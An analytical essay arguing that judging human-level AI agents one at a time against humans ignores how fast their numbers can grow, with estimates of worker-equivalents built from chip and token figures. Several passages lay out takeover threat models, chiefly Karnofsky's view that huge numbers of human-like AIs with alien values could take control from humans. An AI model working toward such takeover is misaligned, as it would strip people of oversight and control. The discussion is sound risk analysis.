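# Population growth of human-level AI agents and the limits of comparing them one by one with humans

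## What does comparing one AI agent with one human leave out?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, taking actions such as running software or sending messages, with little human direction. Several large companies want to build agents that match or exceed people at most mental work. A modest version would be a human-level agent, which could do a broad range of cognitive tasks about as well as an ordinary working adult, though not as well as a top expert.

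Governments will have to decide whether to permit human-level AI agents, and a natural way to do so is to compare them with people. Every country has many adults who act on their own initiative, can do most kinds of tasks and have no special expertise. Most of them do little harm, and employers, police and courts deal with the rest. If an AI agent is no more capable than one of these people and behaves no worse, it is hard to see why anyone would forbid it.

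A per-agent comparison means judging whether AI agents are acceptable by asking whether one agent is more dangerous than one human. This leaves out the number of agents, since permitting a piece of software means permitting more than one copy of it. The comparison does give officials a familiar standard, and it lets them avoid the argument over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human ability.

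### The argument and its missing premise

Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Societies permit billions of autonomous, general-purpose people who are not experts, and on the whole manage them.
2. A human-level AI agent has about the same abilities as one of these people and is no more dangerous.
3. If a society permits and manages one sort of actor, it may permit another sort that is no more dangerous.
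4. So societies may permit human-level AI agents.

Many people would dispute that an AI agent of ordinary ability is no more dangerous than an ordinary person, since nobody can yet predict with confidence how a trained system will behave in a new situation. But even if the claim is true of each agent, it doesn't show that institutions could manage a whole population of them. Courts have shown only that they can cope with about eight billion people. Concluding that they could also cope with AI agents requires assuming that the number of actors stays roughly fixed, or grows slowly enough for institutions to adjust. People leave this assumption unstated when they discuss humans.

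Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, one in a thousand of whom commits a fraud each year. Its fraud office can handle 120 cases a year, so it copes with the 100 it gets. Then 900,000 newcomers arrive within a year, and they commit fraud at the same rate as the existing residents. The town now has 1,000 frauds a year, but the office can still handle only 120. No individual newcomer caused the overload, so examining them one by one would not explain it.

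The example is a little unfair to the newcomers, who also work and pay taxes, and some of whom could join the fraud office. If the office grew tenfold along with the town, residents might notice no difference. So the missing premise is about two growth rates, because a large population is a problem only if the number of actors grows faster than whatever keeps them in order.

### Raising a person and starting a copy

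It has been safe to assume that the world's human population grows slowly. Statistics Times' *World population* puts it at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year, or about 69 million people. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which draws on United Nations data, gives nearly the same rate for the year to October 2025. Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026) describes how growth peaked in 1963, at 2.28% on Statistics Times' figures, and had fallen below 1% by 2020. A population would double in about 84 years at today's rate, compared with about 31 at the 1963 rate. The UN does not expect the world's population to double again. Its 2024 projections, as summarised by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, show a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

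Growth in the number of human adults can also be predicted years in advance. A child takes about two decades to raise and educate, so a government can estimate how many twenty-year-olds it will have in 2046 by counting this year's births and adjusting for deaths and migration. Schools, then employers, then courts know roughly how large each cohort will be before it reaches them.

There is no such notice with software because of how developers make it. As the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), developers start with a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. They repeatedly adjust the weights so that the network scores better at some task, such as predicting the next piece of text. This process is called training, and it takes a huge amount of computation. Running the finished model to produce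 output is called inference. A copy is one running instance of the model. Many copies can run at once because the weights are a file, and running the file does not use it up. To turn a copy into an agent, developers add software that connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and returns the results to the model so it can take the next step.

Developers, then, need to train an agent only once, however much effort that takes. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about copied human minds, told Gizmodo that humans "take decades to build" and need training one at a time, whereas someone who had trained a single digital lawyer could make a billion more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast and exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, provided that hardware is available. Chips cost money and have to be built, but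 the paper points out that manufacturers can add hardware quickly as long as what it produces pays for making it. Starting another AI agent therefore requires spare chips and a deployer (the person or organisation that sets the agent running) who thinks its work is worth the cost of running the chips.

The number of AI agents can also fall overnight if a deployer finds a better use for the chips. Unlike a surplus of people, a surplus of agents can be shut down, which is an advantage only if someone has the authority to do it and wants to.

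### "More-or-less manageable"

Some serious writers defend the per-agent comparison, or at least concede it. Aguirre is one of them, although his essay calls on governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI. He defines such systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks and ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A chess program, for example, is highly competent but has no breadth, while a chat assistant has breadth but mostly waits for its user. Aguirre argues that only humans currently combine high levels of all three, and that the greatest risk comes from machines that do so.

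He then grades general-purpose systems by ability. In the text, he defines "human-competitive" systems as performing a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional, but in the table beside it he sets the level at an average human. The table's definition better fits an argument about people who are not experts. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. Above these he puts full AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would do roughly everything that top experts do, without any help, and then superintelligence, which would outperform experts collectively.

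Aguirre writes that there is a case that human-competitive and expert-competitive AI systems, "even if autonomous, could be manageable". They might be extremely disruptive, he adds, but the world already has many smart people pursuing their own ends, who are "more-or-less manageable". In a footnote, he says that getting people to behave is even harder than aligning AI, which means making it reliably do what people want.

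Human-competitive systems were already in wide use when he wrote in March 2025 (his examples were OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both since superseded), and he thought they had settled in fairly smoothly, like a bright temp whose work needs checking. This experience supports the concession less than it might seem to, because those systems mostly answered questions and left users to act on the answers. The number of copies running at any moment mattered little, since each had a person using it and the number of people is limited.

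Right after this concession, Aguirre writes that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level", and he names three pressures that would push AI past it: developers competing for profit and power, users who must keep up with one another, and AI that becomes able to improve its own design. His main worry is progress beyond human ability. He also mentions numbers in his summary of the dangers, which includes the "rollout of vast numbers of active nonhuman agents", and in a footnote that lists the ease of copying among the structural advantages of a machine competitor. But where he compares AI with people, he asks only what sort of actor is manageable and leaves open how many of them would be.

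His proposals have the same omission. He would impose the heaviest legal liability on systems that score very high on autonomy, generality and intelligence at once, and lighter liability on others, such as a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability. He would also cap the computation behind any AI output and the speed at which a system runs. These rules classify systems by what each one can do. A company running ten million assistants, each harmless on its own and under the caps, would seem to satisfy them as easily as a company running ten.

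### A population explosion

Two years before Aguirre's essay, Wiblin and Harris (2023) published *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview that directly discussed how many AIs there could be. Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His guest, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and reminded listeners that he was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic. After Karnofsky described how AI might speed up its own development, Wiblin observed that people usually tell this as a story about AI becoming very smart, while Karnofsky's version was about AI becoming very numerous, in effect a population explosion.

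Karnofsky agreed, and said one could make "the entire case for being extremely concerned about AI" while assuming that it never becomes smarter than a human. People disagree about what superintelligence means and what it could do, but he said sceptics could forget about it and think instead about a very large number of human-like workers (tens or hundreds of billions, according to the programme's notes). He thought these might be enough to take control of the world out of human hands. Wiblin thought it a pity that advocates had so rarely made this argument, since many listeners stop following at the word "superintelligence".

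Karnofsky drew his mechanism from economic history. For most of the past, he explained, new ideas made people more productive, greater productivity gave them more resources, and more resources meant more surviving children, who had further ideas. Such a loop speeds up over time. It broke a couple of centuries ago, when richer people stopped having more children and, in Wiblin's example, bought another car instead. AI could restore the loop, because a company can turn more money directly into more AI. If those AI workers then found a way to run the same model on half the computation, the existing chips could run twice as many of them, all available to look for further savings.

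Karnofsky, however, was assuming AI as capable as the *most* capable humans. Ordinary working adults do not invent more efficient algorithms, and a billion copies of one might not either, so a population of merely human-level agents might not be able to drive this loop by itself. It would have to grow through deployers buying chips and through efficiency gains made by human researchers or more advanced models. The supply of chips would still determine how fast it grew, and new agents would not need a twenty-year childhood. Karnofsky also said he was scared of a great many capable AIs with values different from ours. He worried about obedient ones too, but for other reasons, including that they might do the bidding of a very bad person.

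Elsewhere in the interview he came close to stating the missing premise himself. He said he "wouldn't really be that worried" if AI had spent a decade somewhat below human ability, a decade at about that level and a decade a little above it, because people would have adapted along the way. He also described how the future could go well. The world already contains a lot of evil people, he said, and law-abiding people keep them in check by outnumbering them. Safe AIs could do the same with dangerous ones. A larger population of agents wouldn't weaken this protection as long as the proportions held and the safe agents were actually used to keep the dangerous ones in check.

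### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is older than today's AI. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagined that engineers might learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which he called an upload, on a computer before anyone worked out how to program intelligence from scratch. In a section headed "A Population Explosion?", he pointed out that uploads would not need raising to adulthood or training for a profession. A copy could start work at once, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories made hardware. The remaining limits would be economic and political, depending on who wanted to pay for copies, who tried to stop them, and how hard they tried.

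That essay already covers much of what people now ask about AI agents. Hanson expected that the number of uploads could grow faster than their total wealth, leaving each one poorer, and that wages would fall. He wondered which copies a court should punish when one commits a crime, and whether "one man, one vote" could survive. Still, he argued that total wealth should rise, and that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

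Hanson's work on growth also reached a wider public through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Early on, Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. But readers took a different message from the book. Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, summed the book up as an argument that advanced AI may threaten humanity's existence and that governments should regulate it heavily, perhaps restricting its development to a small group of approved researchers. Wiblin had this debate in mind when he regretted the neglect of sheer numbers.

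Hanson returned to copied minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his later word for an upload. He warned readers that he was describing a world in which robots dominate, ordinary humans are at the margins and nobody can earn a living by human labour. A critic at Econlib (2016) argued that this warning was misleading because, on Hanson's own account, biological humans have a great life, and ems "dominate" them only in the sense that a company's rank-and-file workers dominate its shareholders. The same critic held that Hanson had exaggerated the difference between ems and AI in general. If that is right, the comparison with shareholders is relevant to AI agents too. The comparison is reassuring for people who own shares, but it doesn't explain how people who have only their wages would come to own some before the copies arrive.

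## How many AI workers can be run today, and how is the number estimated?

Whether institutions can keep up with AI agents depends partly on how many there already are, but nobody keeps a register, so the number has to be estimated. Estimates of the workforce that OpenAI's chips alone could have run in late 2025 range from the equivalent of about 100,000 human workers to about 300 million, the top of one published range. Uncertainty about the chips explains only a little of that gap. It is much harder to decide how much machine output equals one person's day of work.

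### What counts as one agent

"Agent" has no settled meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, draws on several definitions without choosing between them. People who publish totals also count different things.

Copies of a model usually share hardware. A rack of chips loads one set of weights and works on hundreds of tasks at once. Each task counts as a copy here because it proceeds separately. A conversation can stay open for a month while the model runs for only a few seconds. A named "agent" in a company's software, such as an invoice checker, is often just a saved set of instructions and permissions. The company might run no copies of it overnight and five hundred at the end of the month.

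None of these measures labour. For that, the useful unit is the worker-equivalent, meaning the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, calls it a digital worker. The conversion from copies is:

worker-equivalents = copies × speed relative to a human × (hours run per day ÷ hours in a human working day)

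If a working day is eight hours, a thousand copies that work twice as fast as a person and run 24 hours a day amount to 1,000 × 2 × 3 = 6,000 worker-equivalents. The same thousand copies amount to only 125 if they work at half human speed for two hours a day. Speed here counts only work done correctly, so a copy that writes ten pages a minute and gets them all wrong has a speed of zero.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

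In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how much text OpenAI's models produced in a day and how much a person would produce in a working day if thoughts counted as text. They then divided the first number by the second. They measured text in tokens, the units that a model reads or writes, each about three quarters of an English word.

The researchers estimated the daily total in two ways, from chips and from messages. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The researchers used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with about 44% of them, or 480,000,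 doing inference. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the researchers assumed that the inference chips did useful arithmetic at only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. That gives about 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) a day.

Producing a token takes about two FLOP for every weight the model uses. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, its leading model at the time, so the researchers guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

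The simpler method starts from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion a day in June 2025 and at its rate of growth would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. The researchers added a quarter to cover software developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, its interface for other programs, which brought the total to 20 trillion. Their median estimate from both methods combined was about 19 trillion tokens a day.

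The next step is to convert a human working day into tokens. Assuming people think at around 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That figure assumes that a token of human thought is worth the same as a token from GPT-5. The researchers did not want to rely on this assumption, so they made a second conversion using tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

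Mixing the two conversions gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The abstract's figure of "tens of millions" is hard to reconcile with this result. If the median is anywhere near right, it is a large workforce for one company, since the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

Some of the inputs look less reliable now than they did in 2025. Denain and colleagues supported their estimate with Google's total at the time, 980 trillion tokens a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day. But Epoch AI's later work treats a newer Google total as very likely including the text that models read as well as the text they write, and models usually read far more than they write. If the older total did too, it gives little support to an estimate of text written. The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is also high compared with the average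 of about 800 output tokens that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, found in its own traffic. At 800, the estimate based on messages would be 4 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the original figure. However, OpenRouter's users aren't typical ChatGPT users, and other evidence suggests a higher total. OpenAI (2025) announced 6 billion tokens a minute on its API alone, which is 8.6 trillion a day and about twice what the researchers had allowed for, although that figure doesn't separate reading from writing either.

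### How many tokens make a day's work?

Applying the conversion formula to the same numbers shows where the estimate is uncertain. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users now accept, OpenAI would have about 6.3 million copies running at any moment. Each copy runs around the clock, so it works three human working days every day. The estimate is therefore 19 million worker-equivalents multiplied by the speed of a copy relative to a person.

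A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 8.4 tokens a second. A copy writing 35 tokens a second is therefore about four times as fast as a person, and the total comes to roughly 80 million human-equivalent workers. On METR's tasks, however, GPT-5 uses the equivalent of 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work. By that measure, the same copy works at between an eighth of human speed and slightly above human speed, and the total falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Both estimates assume the same machines, but they differ by a factor of up to 33 because they equate a second of human work with different numbers of tokens.

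There is probably no single correct exchange rate between tokens and human work, because it depends on the task. The researchers point out that GPT-5 can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would fill. On a hard programming problem, however, it may write out long chains of reasoning and try several approaches. The projections in *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post about electricity demand, also depend on how many tokens a unit of useful labour requires, which few people have measured.

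An older method avoids tokens altogether. It takes the available computation and divides by the computation of a human brain, commonly put at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A brain running for 24 hours would use about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would support about 116,000 brains, or 100,000 in round numbers. That is about 70 times smaller than 7 million. (Epoch AI's text gives a much larger ratio, which does not match its own two figures.)

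Part of the difference arises because the brain method counts brains that run 24 hours a day, each of which would do the work of three people on eight-hour shifts. The 116,000 brains are therefore equivalent to about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. The rest comes from assuming that a machine needs as much arithmetic as a brain to produce the same thought. Based on Epoch AI's guesses, GPT-5 could write at the pace of human thinking with 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than a brain is assumed to need. The brain method may still be informative about an AI that could do everything a brain does, but nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and the method is a poor guide to the output of current models.

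Milkweed's *Compute as People* takes a third approach, based on prices. From what AI companies charge for the tokens used in METR's tests and the cost of renting an H100, he calculated that one H100 does about an hour of expert human labour in half an hour, on tasks that models already solve. The world's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could therefore do 8 million hours of work every hour. He compared this with about 1 billion knowledge workers and concluded that AI, even if it could do every white-collar task, would add only about 1% to their number. Here too the estimate should be adjusted for shifts, since chips can run 24 hours a day and people work about eight. His 8 million would then be 24 million worker-equivalents, or over 2%. With the same ratio and shift adjustment, the 480,000 H100-equivalents in the OpenAI estimate come to about 2.9 million workers, which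 is near the bottom of the range from METR's tasks. The two results are not fully independent, because both calculations rely on METR.

### Which work the count covers

A figure of 7 million digital workers means that OpenAI had enough chips to match 7 million people *on the tasks its models could do*, if there were enough of those tasks. As Epoch AI makes clear, it does not mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. A job that is nine tenths suitable for AI still needs a person for the other tenth, however many chips are available.

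METR's tests give the best-known measure of how far this limit has moved. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the method. METR timed hired programmers on software problems of very different lengths. One problem, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took them about eight hours. METR then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes.

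GPT-5's horizon was around three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, or two working days, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic built in 2026. This was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, so nobody has a reliable figure for the upper limit. The one-hour tasks behind the 2025 estimate are now well within both models' horizons.

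Most employers would not accept an agent that succeeds only half the time. METR also calculates a horizon at 80% reliability, which is shorter for every model because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts needs two attempts, on average, to produce one result, so the same chips provide half as many worker-equivalents as they would if it always succeeded. With 80% success, the count falls by only a fifth. Both figures assume that failures are easy to spot. In programming, a test can show whether the code runs, but failures in other work are often harder to detect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, still prefers the time horizon to any other single benchmark, but the time horizon is designed to measure coding and AI research, and a long horizon there doesn't show that a model could manage a warehouse or calm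 an angry customer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence from real work, done by coding agents that the company's research staff use. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The agents did much of the work, but counting each one as a worker-equivalent leaves out the human help.

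The total is therefore still closer to a large pool of labour with a narrow set of skills than to a population of human-level agents, which would have to handle a broad range of tasks. Seven million workers would be a small addition to the world's working population, which is more than a hundred times larger, but they could overwhelm a single profession or government office if deployers assigned them all to it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies, for example, have a combined staff of only about 10,000.

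### The estimate with 2026 figures

OpenAI has far more chips than it did when Denain and colleagues made their calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of its computing in 2025 went to inference, which implies roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for running models, or 1.8 times the earlier figure. If nothing else had changed, the estimate would rise from 19 trillion tokens to 34 trillion, and from 7 million workers to nearly 13 million. The interval for workers would run from 700,000 to more than 500 million. But other things have changed. Newer models may be larger, and they may need more or fewer tokens for the same job.

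Adding Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's main AI lab and SpaceXAI, which also run agents, brings the total for late 2025 to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's stock at around 20 million. Most of it is used outside these labs, for purposes including biology, robotics and the systems that choose what people see online.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows a more direct calculation, because it estimates how many tokens the world produces and how many it could produce. Google said in 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, and the newsletter Exponential View has estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion a second. Most of those tokens are text that the models read, so dividing the world total by 240,000 tokens per working day, which gives 1.8 billion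 workers, would overstate the number. If a model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, as Epoch AI assumes for general use, Google's models write about 130 million tokens a second and all providers' models together write about 560 million.

Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could write tokens if they all ran an open model called Kimi K2.6. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so reusing GPT-5's token counts is reasonable, if a little rough. The speed depends heavily on how much the model has to read before it writes. With 8,000 tokens to read per request, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000, which is typical for coding agents, they could write 6 billion, and with 128,000, which a long coding session can easily reach, 500 million.

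The table puts these volumes through both of the conversions from the 2025 estimate.

| Basis | Tokens written per day | Workers at 240,000 tokens per working day | Workers at 0.8–8 million tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 estimate | 19 trillion | 80 million | 2.4–24 million |
| OpenAI, chips of December 2025 | 34 trillion | 140 million | 4.3–43 million |
| Google, actual traffic in 2026 | 11 trillion | 47 million | 1.4–14 million |
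| All providers, actual traffic in 2026 | 48 trillion | 200 million | 6–60 million |
| All Blackwell chips, 128,000 tokens read per request | 43 trillion | 180 million | 5.4–54 million |
| All Blackwell chips, 25,000 tokens read per request | 520 trillion | 2.2 billion | 65–650 million |
| All Blackwell chips, 8,000 tokens read per request | 1,700 trillion | 7.2 billion | 220 million–2.2 billion |

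The right-hand column is more reliable because it comes from tasks that models actually completed. The rows for 25,000 and 128,000 tokens best match how agents work, since an agent that has been running for hours carries a long record of what it has done. These rows suggest that the Blackwell chips could support between 5 and 650 million worker-equivalents if their owners used them for nothing else. The lowest figures are probably too low, because Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, whereas an agent taking many steps can store much of what it has read and avoid processing it again.

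The estimates in the rows for actual traffic are lower, at 6 to 60 million worldwide. Even these overstate the labour involved, because Google's traffic includes many summaries shown above search results, which save readers a few seconds each.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay on the personal site 01.me, provides a rough cross-check. It estimates 6.8 million digital employees worldwide in early 2026, almost the same number that Epoch AI gave for OpenAI alone. It assumes that about 6 million H100-equivalent chips exist, that 60% of them are used for inference, and that each eight-chip server runs 15 employees, who each write 100 tokens a second. At that rate, an employee would write 2.9 million tokens in eight hours, well within the range from METR's tasks. The 6.8 million employees all work at once, so counting three eight-hour shifts a day gives 20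 million worker-equivalents. Using Epoch AI's figure of 20 million chips instead of 6 million raises that to nearly 70 million. This is at the bottom of the table's range for 25,000-token requests, about as close as such crude calculations can be expected to agree.

All of these figures are already out of date. The chip counts date from late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet in December 2025. Token volumes have also grown. Google's models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through its API in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), and 32 billion a year later, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026).

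### Agents already at work

A few companies have disclosed how many agents they actually run, at least in their own offices, in addition to the estimates of how many companies could run.

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). This count covers the company's most-used internal platform and excludes agents run by customers. If the 30,000 agents worked at human speed, they would equal 90,000 human workers, because the platform runs around the clock. At an eighth of human speed, near the slow end of the range from METR's tasks, they would equal about 11,000.

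Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent averaged about one decision every 80 seconds, day and night. For an outside institution such as a regulator or a help desk, a count of actions may be more informative than a count of agents or worker-equivalents, because the institution has to deal with what the agents send it.

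OpenAI counts the hours its agents run. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people had worked. An hour of running is not equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent that takes three hours to do what a person would do in one still adds three hours to the count. Converting agent-workdays into human workdays therefore requires a figure for the agents' speed, which OpenAI does not supply.

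Use is also very uneven, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users inside the company regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work (seven and a half working days) done in a single day by running several agents at once. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million tokens written per employee per day. On METR's tasks, that would be worth between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter workers per employee.

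These disclosures come from companies that build AI and whose staff can use it freely, so they can't be extrapolated to the whole economy. But they show that one organisation can already run tens of thousands of agents at the same time, with people still directing them.

Estimates of a billion or more agents usually rely on a looser definition of an agent. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. Counting each reply as the work of a separate agent would have given billions of agents, nearly all of which lasted a few seconds. A software company that counts saved configurations could add a million agents overnight without starting any more copies. Counting configurations is useful for legal purposes, since each should have an owner whom a court could hold responsible, but it doesn't measure how much work the agents do. Estimating that would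 require knowing how many copies of each configuration are running, for how long, and how quickly they finish tasks.

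## How fast could the number grow, and what could hold it back?

Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents was for one company's chips in late 2025. If that number doubled every year, it would pass 1 billion in about seven years. If it grew fivefold every year, it would do so in about three. Governments could plan for the slower growth much more easily. Forecasters have tried to estimate which rate is likelier, some starting from the computation used to train a model and others from the chips the industry expects to make.

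### From one training run to many copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and the developer still has the chips when training ends. If it spends the same amount of computation again on running the model, then:

copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation to run one copy for a year

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI could run for a year on the amount of computation used to train it. He adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated the computation that human-level AI might need by comparing it with biological brains. Karnofsky assumed that an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036, and that it would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run.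 A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy would use about 3.15 × 10^21 FLOP a year. At that rate, 10^30 FLOP would run about 320 million copies for a year, or in his words "several hundred million".

He estimated that the result was 5% to 10% of the world's 5 billion working-age people. If each copy worked three eight-hour shifts a day, 320 million copies running at human speed would do the work of about 950 million people.

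Karnofsky chose these two inputs, rather than Cotra's central estimates, to describe AI that arrives fairly soon. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation she estimated, and that training takes ten times the computation she expected anyone to have available by 2036. He thought her central estimates would give even more copies, but at a later date.

The number is much smaller for present models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per training token, and running the model takes about two FLOP per weight per token. The number of weights cancels out, so the number of copies that the training computation could run for a year is three times the training tokens divided by the tokens one copy writes in a year. A copy writing 35 tokens a second writes about 1.1 billion a year. The computation needed to train a model on 50 trillion tokens would therefore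 run about 140,000 copies for a year, less than a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Developers now also use computation to have models attempt problems and to reward the successes, which would raise the number somewhat.

However, developers no longer have to rely on the chips from one training run. OpenAI's chips could have run about 6.3 million copies at once in the 2025 estimate, because the company uses a large part of its fleet for inference. The training ratio explains why a developer can start with a large workforce on the day it finishes a model, but the size of the fleet is a better guide to later growth.

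Models that compute for longer on each task weaken the ratio. Each copy costs about the same to run per second, so the number of copies hardly changes, but each one finishes less work. If Karnofsky's AI needed ten times as many tokens for a job as he assumed, his estimate of 950 million worker-equivalents would fall to 95 million. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use 1,000 times more tokens per task than standard code reasoning and chat (reported in Quartz, 2026).

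That figure exaggerates the loss, since the agents' tasks are longer and much of the text they process is text they have already seen. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that such stored text makes up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter. Reusing it costs far less than processing it from scratch. gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an exchange between the philosopher Toby Ord and Denain, one of the researchers behind the 7 million figure. Denain accepted Ord's point that newer training methods lead models to use more inference, but replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast that the extra expense soon disappears. If Denain is right, longer computation limits the number of agents at the newest level of ability and delays growth in the number at any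 fixed level by a year or two.

### Forecasts for 2027

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI", in which the resources used to train a model can run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the chip clusters companies expect to have by about 2027. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in the world around then. Amodei thinks such AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer.

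*AI 2027* is a scenario, written in 2025, in which AI takes over the work of AI research. Its supplement on chips, the *Compute Forecast*, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be running about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing resources, mostly chips specialised for inference. The forecast assumes the company will already have made large gains in efficiency.

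Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be supplied with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 to 2027, and how many agents those chips could run. They concluded that the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, gives the range for the most capable models as 33 to 171 million agents running at once.

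The table converts these numbers into worker-equivalents, assuming every copy runs 24 hours a day. Li and Bye's agents have no stated speed here, so their row uses the range GPT-5 achieved on METR's tasks at 35 tokens a second.

| Forecast | Copies at once | Speed relative to a person | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, AI arriving around 2036 | 320 million | 1 | 950 million |
| Amodei, for each million copies, about 2027 | 1 million | 10–100 | 30–300 million |
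| AI 2027, 6% of one company's computing, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 150 million |
| Li and Bye, all chips shipped 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | 0.125–1.25 | 12–640 million |

The totals are similar, but the estimates behind them differ greatly. Amodei and *AI 2027* describe minds well beyond any human expert, so counting the output of those minds in ordinary working days leaves out most of the concern that both raise. Their numbers also cover one developer, while Li and Bye's cover the whole industry. Only Li and Bye describe models that already exist, and after conversion the top of their range is still about fifty times the bottom. Their estimate is the most useful of the four for a government that wants to know how many agents might soon be at work, because it assumes no breakthrough in ability.

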